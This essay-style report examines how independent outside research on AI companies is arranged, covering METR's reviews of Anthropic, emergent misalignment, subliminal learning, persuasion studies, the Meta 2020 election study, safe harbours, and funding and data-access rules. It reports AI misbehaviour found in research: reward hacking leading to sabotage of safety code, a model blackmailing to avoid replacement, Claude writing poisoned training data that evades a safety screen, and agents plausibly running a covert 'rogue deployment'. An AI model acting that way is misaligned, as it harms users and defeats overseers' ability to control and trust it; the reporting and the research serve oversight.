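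METR had already criticised Anthropic in May, when its review of the company's February risk report found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that offered little evidence about overall risk (METR, 2026). METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge (summarised in METR's *Progress Report*, 2026). Anthropic still gave METR access that August, and shared more internal data than before. Criticism did not end the access in this case, but one company's behaviour towards one well-known evaluator proves little about how others would fare.

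NPR reports that the assessment also made people in the field worry about how close companies are to having AI build its successors, and that some called for new regulation. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents these measures as steps towards principles he wants in law. METR's findings may have influenced him, but he had already called for a slower pace in September, while METR was still at work.

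### A discovery made through a public API

Some of the most influential recent work on alignment began without a company partner. In February 2025, Jan Betley of Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. On a set of eight questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the resulting model's answers were misaligned. For example, it suggested that AI should enslave people. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

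The team then changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, but the effect almost disappeared. The model had apparently learned the malice implied by secretly giving someone insecure code, and applied it elsewhere.

None of the researchers worked for an AI company. They came across the effect by accident while studying whether models can describe their own habits. Their main experiment needed only OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which any customer could pay for, and they found a weaker version of the effect in an open model. OpenAI's decision to sell that access mattered more here than any partnership would have.

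Companies took up the finding quickly. In June 2025 OpenAI researchers found a pattern in GPT-4o's internal activity, which they called a "toxic persona", that helped produce the misaligned answers. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the model's normal behavior. Outsiders could not have analyzed GPT-4o's internal activity themselves. But in the same month Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, reproduced the effect in open models small enough for almost any university to run.

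In November 2025 Anthropic reported that the problem could arise without anyone writing bad examples. Its researchers let a model learn to cheat on coding exercises taken from the company's real training. The model then misbehaved more widely, and in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code meant for safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these exercises removed most of the wider misbehaviour, much as the security-class request had in Betley's experiment. Anthropic said it had begun using this method to train Claude. This is the clearest change to a product among the cases here, and it came from company researchers building on an outside discovery.

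### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Several of the same outside researchers also worked on a joint paper, *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025). Two Anthropic fellows, Alex Cloud and Minh Le, led the work, with co-authors at Truthful AI, a Polish university, another nonprofit and Anthropic. The team told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of those lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

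Misalignment also passed through the numbers. Training on insecure code had made one teacher model misaligned, and its student gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

A short calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose that fine-tuning has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount *d*. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how a model's outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. If the student takes one small training step towards copying those outputs, its weights change by

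*s* = *c* *J*ᵀ*Jd*,

where *c* is a positive number that depends on the size of the step. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

*s* · *d* = *c* |*Jd*|².

A square is never negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or, at worst, neither towards nor away from it. This holds for prompts on any subject, including lists of numbers. It does require both models to start from the same weights, and the researchers found that traits usually did not pass between different kinds of model. The calculation covers only one small step, so the experiments were needed to show that the effect survives full training.

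The result is bad news for any company that trains new models on the output of older ones and relies on filters to keep the data clean. But the main experiments used OpenAI's models, so the result was not specific to Anthropic. Results about Claude are a better test of what Anthropic will tolerate. In June 2025, for example, Aengus Lynch of University College London and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, reported that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs of an invented scenario in which it faced replacement.

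Anthropic's own staff have since shown another way past such filters. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen but still make a small research model misaligned. They let Claude practise against the screen, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by using fiction and role-play.

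In this line of research, companies have been quick to publish faults in their own methods. But the topic suits them unusually well, because researchers can test a new idea in days without involving users, and a company that understands the problem can train better models. Companies may not be as open about research that doesn't benefit them.

### Persuasion

Without a company, researchers can still study questions that require thousands of people, as a June 2026 study of persuasion shows. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner, Hewitt and colleagues report four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They compared AI systems with ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from the world championships. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the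 experts chose their topics, prepared in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from supplying more information, faster. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length, experts could match it after some coaching.

The team includes researchers from Oxford, Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The study needed a model that follows instructions, a way to slow it down and shorten its messages, and a great many participants. Researchers can get the model through an ordinary API and build the tools to control its speed and message length themselves. Funding was probably the greater obstacle, and a government institute can provide it. The institute depends on companies' goodwill to test models before release, but this study did not need that access.

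Nobody needs permission to run such experiments, so other groups can check them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews several, and their results differ on whether tailoring a message to the reader makes it more persuasive. One group found tailored messages significantly more persuasive, while Hackenburg and others had earlier found only a small effect. Researchers can settle the question by running more experiments, but only OpenAI can repeat the analysis of ChatGPT's logs if someone doubts it.

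The persuasion study does not show how often chatbots change people's minds in everyday use. Measuring that would require usage logs. The study also gives companies nothing simple to fix, because chatbots persuade people by quickly giving them many relevant facts, which is much of what people use them for. Companies are therefore less likely to act on this result than on a method that makes training safer.

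### Results that nobody sees

All these examples are published papers, and most are well known. They show that joint work can produce important and sometimes unwelcome results, but not how often it does.

Suppose two companies each take part in ten joint studies. The first gets unwelcome results in two and lets researchers publish all ten. The second gets unwelcome results in eight and blocks six of those. Readers see two papers with unwelcome results from each company. The second may look more candid, because such papers make up half of the four it published, compared with a fifth of the first company's ten.

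Research that never began is even harder to count, but METR's work at Anthropic provides a rare known example of a question that was dropped. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Outsiders know this only because METR disclosed it.

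## Which safeguards keep joint research independent?

METR could tell readers about the dropped check because its terms let it describe the access it had. Researchers in other fields have tried more elaborate protections. The most thorough trial so far was a study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election, in which their owner, Meta, worked with 17 outside academics.

### The 2020 election study

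Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company. They controlled the design of each study and had the final say over the text. They also registered their planned analyses before seeing the results, so that nobody could switch to a more convenient one later. An outside observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, sat in on 350 online meetings, interviewed people on both sides, and read e-mails, drafts and journal reviews.

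The first four papers came out in July 2023. For three of them, the team changed what consenting users saw for three months around the election. They showed posts in chronological order instead of letting the algorithm rank them, hid reshared posts, or cut content from like-minded sources by about a third. Each change clearly altered what people saw, but none measurably changed how polarised their political attitudes were. The fourth paper used data on about 208 million American users and found that liberals and conservatives saw largely separate political news.

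Wagner judged the papers rigorous and trustworthy. But in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and said it should not be a model for future projects. Meta could refuse anything that might endanger users' privacy or break its legal obligations. It also ruled out experiments with new features, so the academics could switch off something Facebook already did but could not design and test a feed intended to reduce polarisation.

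The academics did not have the raw data either. Meta would have given it to them if they had become temporary employees, but they refused in order to stay independent, according to Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* Instead, they checked code and watched Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen. They also had to know what to ask for. One team requested data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that they could have used network data, since another team in the project had some. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

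Meta also influenced which results the public heard first. Its researchers told Wagner that they expected the experiments with users' feeds to show small effects, and they recommended finishing those papers first. This was a reasonable order, because experiments are quicker to analyse than studies that combine several kinds of data. The academics agreed, and the first headlines were mostly about how little effect Facebook seemed to have.

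The academics had more control over publicity. They hired their own press team and stopped Meta from releasing a statement by Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, before the papers appeared. When Clegg published it, he cited the studies as further evidence that Meta's platforms do not cause harmful polarisation on their own. Wagner and *Science* both thought this went beyond the findings.

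Registering the analyses in advance was useful, but it did not settle how strong a result had to be before researchers reported an effect. In a later paper from the project, people who stayed off Facebook before the election appeared 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump. A difference that large would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time, below the usual 5% threshold. After a correction for the number of outcomes tested, that probability rose to 7.6%, and the paper treated the effect as not significant. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* objects that Meta's researchers had not applied such a correction when reporting that its platforms raised turnout. The correction is normal practice, and the academics controlled the analysis, so this is poor evidence of interference. Still, the uneven use of the correction means that readers who compare the two sets of papers will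 find it easier to see benefits than harms.

The most serious dispute came in 2024, when Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues wrote in *Science* about the experiment with the time-ordered feed. From early November 2020, partway through the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary changes to its ordinary feed, which the comparison group saw, to reduce election misinformation. The paper had reported that people with the time-ordered feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources, and Bagchi and colleagues argued that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from misinformation.

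Suppose untrustworthy sources normally supply 4% of posts in both kinds of feed. If emergency measures reduce this to 3% in the ordinary feed, the time-ordered feed will appear to contain a third more misinformation, even though the ordinary feed's algorithm makes no difference.

Andrew Guess and colleagues, who wrote the original paper, replied that they had already warned that results might differ with another algorithm or at another time. Meta had also spoken publicly about some of the emergency measures in 2020. The experiment remains a fair comparison of the two feeds as they were that autumn. But the academics' control of the text did not protect the study from a product change they had not fully taken into account. Requiring Meta to give them a dated list of changes to the feed would have taken very little effort. The same rule would be useful in any long study of a chatbot, since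 AI companies update their models so often.

### What each safeguard can fix

The election study's rules mainly protected the analysis and the text, and left the choice of data and experiments largely to Meta. The table shows other safeguards, which address different problems.

| Safeguard | Problem it mainly addresses | Who still chooses the question |
|---|---|---|
| Contractual right to publish | Publication | The company and the researcher, when they agree on a project |
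| Published working conditions | Disclosure | The company and the researcher, as above |
| Legal safe harbour | Access to released products | The researcher |
| Pooled money awarded at arm's length | Choice of projects | Whoever sets the fund's subject, then the applicants |
| Public computing and shared tools | Access to computing and open models | The researcher, if the operator approves |
| Legal right to data | Access to company records | The researcher, within the limits of the law |

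### A right to publish

METR's reports on Anthropic from autumn 2026 show that the terms of publication can vary even between the same two organisations. On 1 September, METR (2026) released a short evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1. METR wrote the first draft without pay, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final version. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither. In response to Anthropic's comments, METR clarified some wording and improved part of its methodology, but did not change its conclusions.

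Anthropic could redact only non-public information from the November assessment of how much AI speeds up research, yet it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This is probably because the November team had spent weeks with company data, so there was much more to remove than in the project by Jurkovic and colleagues, who had read a single internal report. Counting redactions is therefore a bad way to compare the independence of two projects. A better way is to ask whether the company could have changed the conclusions, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions from the November assessment.

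A right to publish doesn't let researchers choose the topic. METR's October review and one of its November reports assessed sections of Anthropic's risk report, so Anthropic had already decided which risks to cover. Even with a strong publication clause, an academic can't publish a study of lonely users if the company never agreed to the study.

### Published working conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations that includes METR and Transluce, has written a standard called AEF-1 on independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. Evaluators fill in a checklist about their access, funding and conflicts of interest, and publish it with their results. Transluce will do this for its pilot at OpenAI. The main evidence that the method works is that it has already disclosed details that critics can object to.

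In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the study of undisclosed ties in social media research, points out that the checklist covers only evaluators who "simultaneously work" for the company or its direct competitors, not those who did so last month or hope to next month. One member of METR's team for the November assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the checklist answer was still "No". METR itself had disclosed the talks, but the checklist question was too narrow to cover them. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about the previous 48 months.

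The ownership rules have a similar gap. AEF-1 bars the company being assessed from controlling the evaluator, but it does not expressly bar that company's rivals from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of the assessors at OpenAI. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the rules of two American heart associations, which let an expert with ties to a maker of a competing drug join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. There is no sign that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and the gap would be easy to close.

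A harder problem is that organisations that use the rules can also help write them. METR's staff contributed to AEF-1, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), and METR also uses it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman also describes the Forum's members as closely linked to one another, to AI companies and to the charities of the effective altruism movement, which has put a lot of money into preventing catastrophes from AI. Shared donors could lead a dozen organisations to overlook the same subjects, even though they don't give a company control over anyone's findings.

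In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, signed by more than a hundred people, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatories want evaluators to have the same access as a company's own senior risk assessors, direct contact with its board, and protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. They would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests, such as security and customers' sensitive information. OpenAI's pilots, announced two months later, do not meet several of these conditions.

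The signatories also ask companies to bring in several organisations with different expertise "across a range of priority risk areas". This is the only condition that directly addresses which questions are studied, and it does not specify who sets the priorities. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people. If a company invites an evaluator to study sabotage by AI agents, the company has chosen the topic, even if the evaluator is fully independent.

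### Safe harbours for uninvited testing

Researchers can test a released product without an invitation, but they risk losing their accounts or being sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed in March 2024 that AI companies make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue people who test a system in good faith and report what they find responsibly. The second, a technical safe harbour, is not to suspend those people's accounts, and to offer an independent appeal if a suspension happens anyway. More than a hundred researchers signed an open letter in support.

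In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to support researchers' request for an exemption from the law against bypassing digital locks. It concluded that most of their difficulties came from companies' terms of use and account bans, which an exemption would not change.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators who follow certain rules, such as leaving users' confidential data alone. They also promise to give an adequate number of evaluators free access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, but Meta refused. The code covers only large-scale "systemic" risks, and companies assess the applications for access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that the code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining the term,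 while many evaluators still get limited information and little time.

Companies worry that a safe harbour would give criminals an excuse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends protecting only people who follow established good practice. Software security offers some reassurance, because the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors since 2022 not to charge good-faith security researchers with hacking, and many software firms make similar promises.

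A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on other companies' models too, a complication that ordinary software mostly lacks. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a central office that would pass each flaw report to every affected company and, after a delay, to the public. Such an office could also keep a record, which AI safety lacks, of what researchers found and when the companies learned of it.

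Nobody has measured whether safe harbours lead researchers to run tests they would otherwise have avoided, but safe harbours do affect which questions researchers choose. With one in place, the doctoral student who dropped a risky experiment to protect her account could go back to it if it needed only the released product.

### Money at arm's length

The best-known model for keeping joint research independent is the Health Effects Institute, which the US Environmental Protection Agency and motor vehicle manufacturers founded in 1980 to study air pollution. Each side pays about half of its core budget. The institute asks its sponsors for their views on its research plan, but one independent committee selects the studies and another reviews the results.

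The institute's most important test began with a 1993 Harvard study of six American cities, which found that people in the most polluted city died at a rate 26% higher than people in the cleanest. Industry groups attacked the study and demanded the data. Harvard gave the data to the institute, which chose a new team to reanalyse them. In 2000 the team reported nearly the same result, which supported tighter limits on fine particles. Car makers partly funded the institute, yet it confirmed a finding that was expensive for them. One success doesn't prove that the design always works, but few other safeguards have passed such a test.

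The nearest equivalent in AI safety is the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute launched in 2025. Its backers include government bodies, charities, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and, since early 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft. In February 2026 the institute announced grants for 60 projects from a fund of £27 million. A company can contribute to the fund without choosing which projects receive grants, so it can't reward a professor it favours or cancel the contract of one whose findings it dislikes.

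The Health Effects Institute studies the harm that its sponsors' products do to people, whereas the Alignment Project pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend. That research is valuable, and companies would like more of it. But a sociologist who wanted to spend two years studying how AI affects lonely teenagers would have to look elsewhere for funding, even if the committee treated her proposal fairly. The NSF's fairness programme with Amazon had the same limit. To change which questions academics ask, companies would have to fund a body whose subject included the effects of AI on its users, and let that body write the calls for proposals.

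Several people have proposed broader funds. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pool money in an AI Assessment Fund started by their own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) instead proposes an independent body to fund and accredit evaluators, which would put more distance between them and the companies. Under either plan, a company contributing voluntarily could stop paying after a bad year, so a compulsory levy would be safer.

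Refusing company money altogether is the simplest rule, and the academics in the election study followed it. Wagner told Hendrix that this was one reason the study couldn't serve as a model. The academics had university money for research assistants and a press team, which scholars in many other countries lack.

### Public computing and shared tools

Researchers with their own computing power don't have to ask an AI company for credits. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation and other agencies began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics computing time, data and models. The foundation also funds a service at Northeastern University that lets researchers run interpretability experiments on large open models from an ordinary laptop. Both make it cheaper to study unfashionable questions. But companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft contributed to the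 pilot, so even public infrastructure can depend partly on company contributions. Access to a supercomputer also doesn't give researchers company data, such as records of what people say to ChatGPT.

Researchers can collect some of those records themselves. Academics built WildChat, the collection Anthropic's partners used to practise their questions, by offering the public a free chatbot in return for permission to publish the conversations. A version released in 2025 contains more than three million conversations, though people may confide less when they know others will read what they write.

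Social media researchers have found a way to run experiments without a platform's permission. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues wrote a browser extension that used a language model to rerank posts in the feeds of 1,256 American users of X for ten days. Some users saw fewer posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democracy, and others saw more. Feelings towards the other party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale in the first group and cooled by about the same amount in the second. Meta had refused to test this kind of invented feature in 2020. *Platform-independent experiments on social media* summarises a commentary by Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, who see such tools as a middle ground between laboratory studies and rare partnerships with platforms. Tucker helped lead the academics in one such partnership, the election study.

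A similar browser extension could reduce flattery in a chatbot's replies for a random half of volunteers. It would exclude people who use the phone app, and the company that runs the chatbot could break it with an update.

### Legal rights to data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to removing the need for the company's permission. It applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which generally means more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher who wants non-public data applies to a national regulator, shows that she is independent of commercial interests, discloses her funding and explains which systemic risk she will study. The regulator then decides whether to approve the application. The company can object that disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must then propose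 another way to provide the data.

Researchers have been able to apply only since October 2025, so it is too early to judge the results. The Commission showed that it will enforce the law when it fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

The right extends to a chatbot only if the Commission designates it as one of these services. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, well above the threshold. Where the law applies, a researcher could ask for the records needed to study flattery over six months without persuading the company that the question is interesting. She would still have to tie the question to a systemic risk listed in the law, such as serious harm to people's mental well-being.

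Other new laws give access to regulators or auditors instead of academics. Draft rules under the EU's AI Act would let the Commission inspect model weights and use any level of access that the company gives its own staff, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026). MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Illinois will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits from 2028 and publish summaries. The auditors will check compliance, so the law and the company's own commitments will largely determine what they examine.

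### The companies' objections

AI companies object to wider access mainly on security grounds. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites security and commercial secrecy as the reasons the company gives a few trusted evaluators extensive access and lets them publish their conclusions, instead of publishing everything itself.

Attackers target outside evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that thieves stole a key to its account for public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but a university department with no security staff might lose sensitive data in a similar attack.

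The objection is strongest against handing over model weights and weakest against letting someone read documents on the company's premises. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and with firms they hire to attack their systems. Technical methods can also help. MINT Research describes a recent pilot in which an evaluator tested a Google model without letting Google see the test prompts, so neither side had to trust the other with everything.

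Giving researchers access to data can also threaten users' privacy. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic's personality quiz harvested data on up to 87 million Facebook users, which a political consultancy then obtained. But companies can also use privacy as an excuse. In August 2021 Facebook shut down the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers had agreed to share the political advertisements they saw, and cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. The Commission replied publicly that the settlement did not prevent good-faith research. It could correct Facebook because the rule was public, but no outsider has the standing to do that when the only rule is a company's own policy.

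Cost is the weakest objection for the largest firms, but it matters for small ones, which is presumably why Illinois set a revenue threshold. Firms also need engineers to explain the logs, prepare the data and answer questions, and the engineers who can do this are usually busy with the next model. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) supports outside assessment "where appropriate", as a complement to companies' own tests. If the company decides what is appropriate, it will find it easiest to spend its engineers' time on questions it also wants answered.
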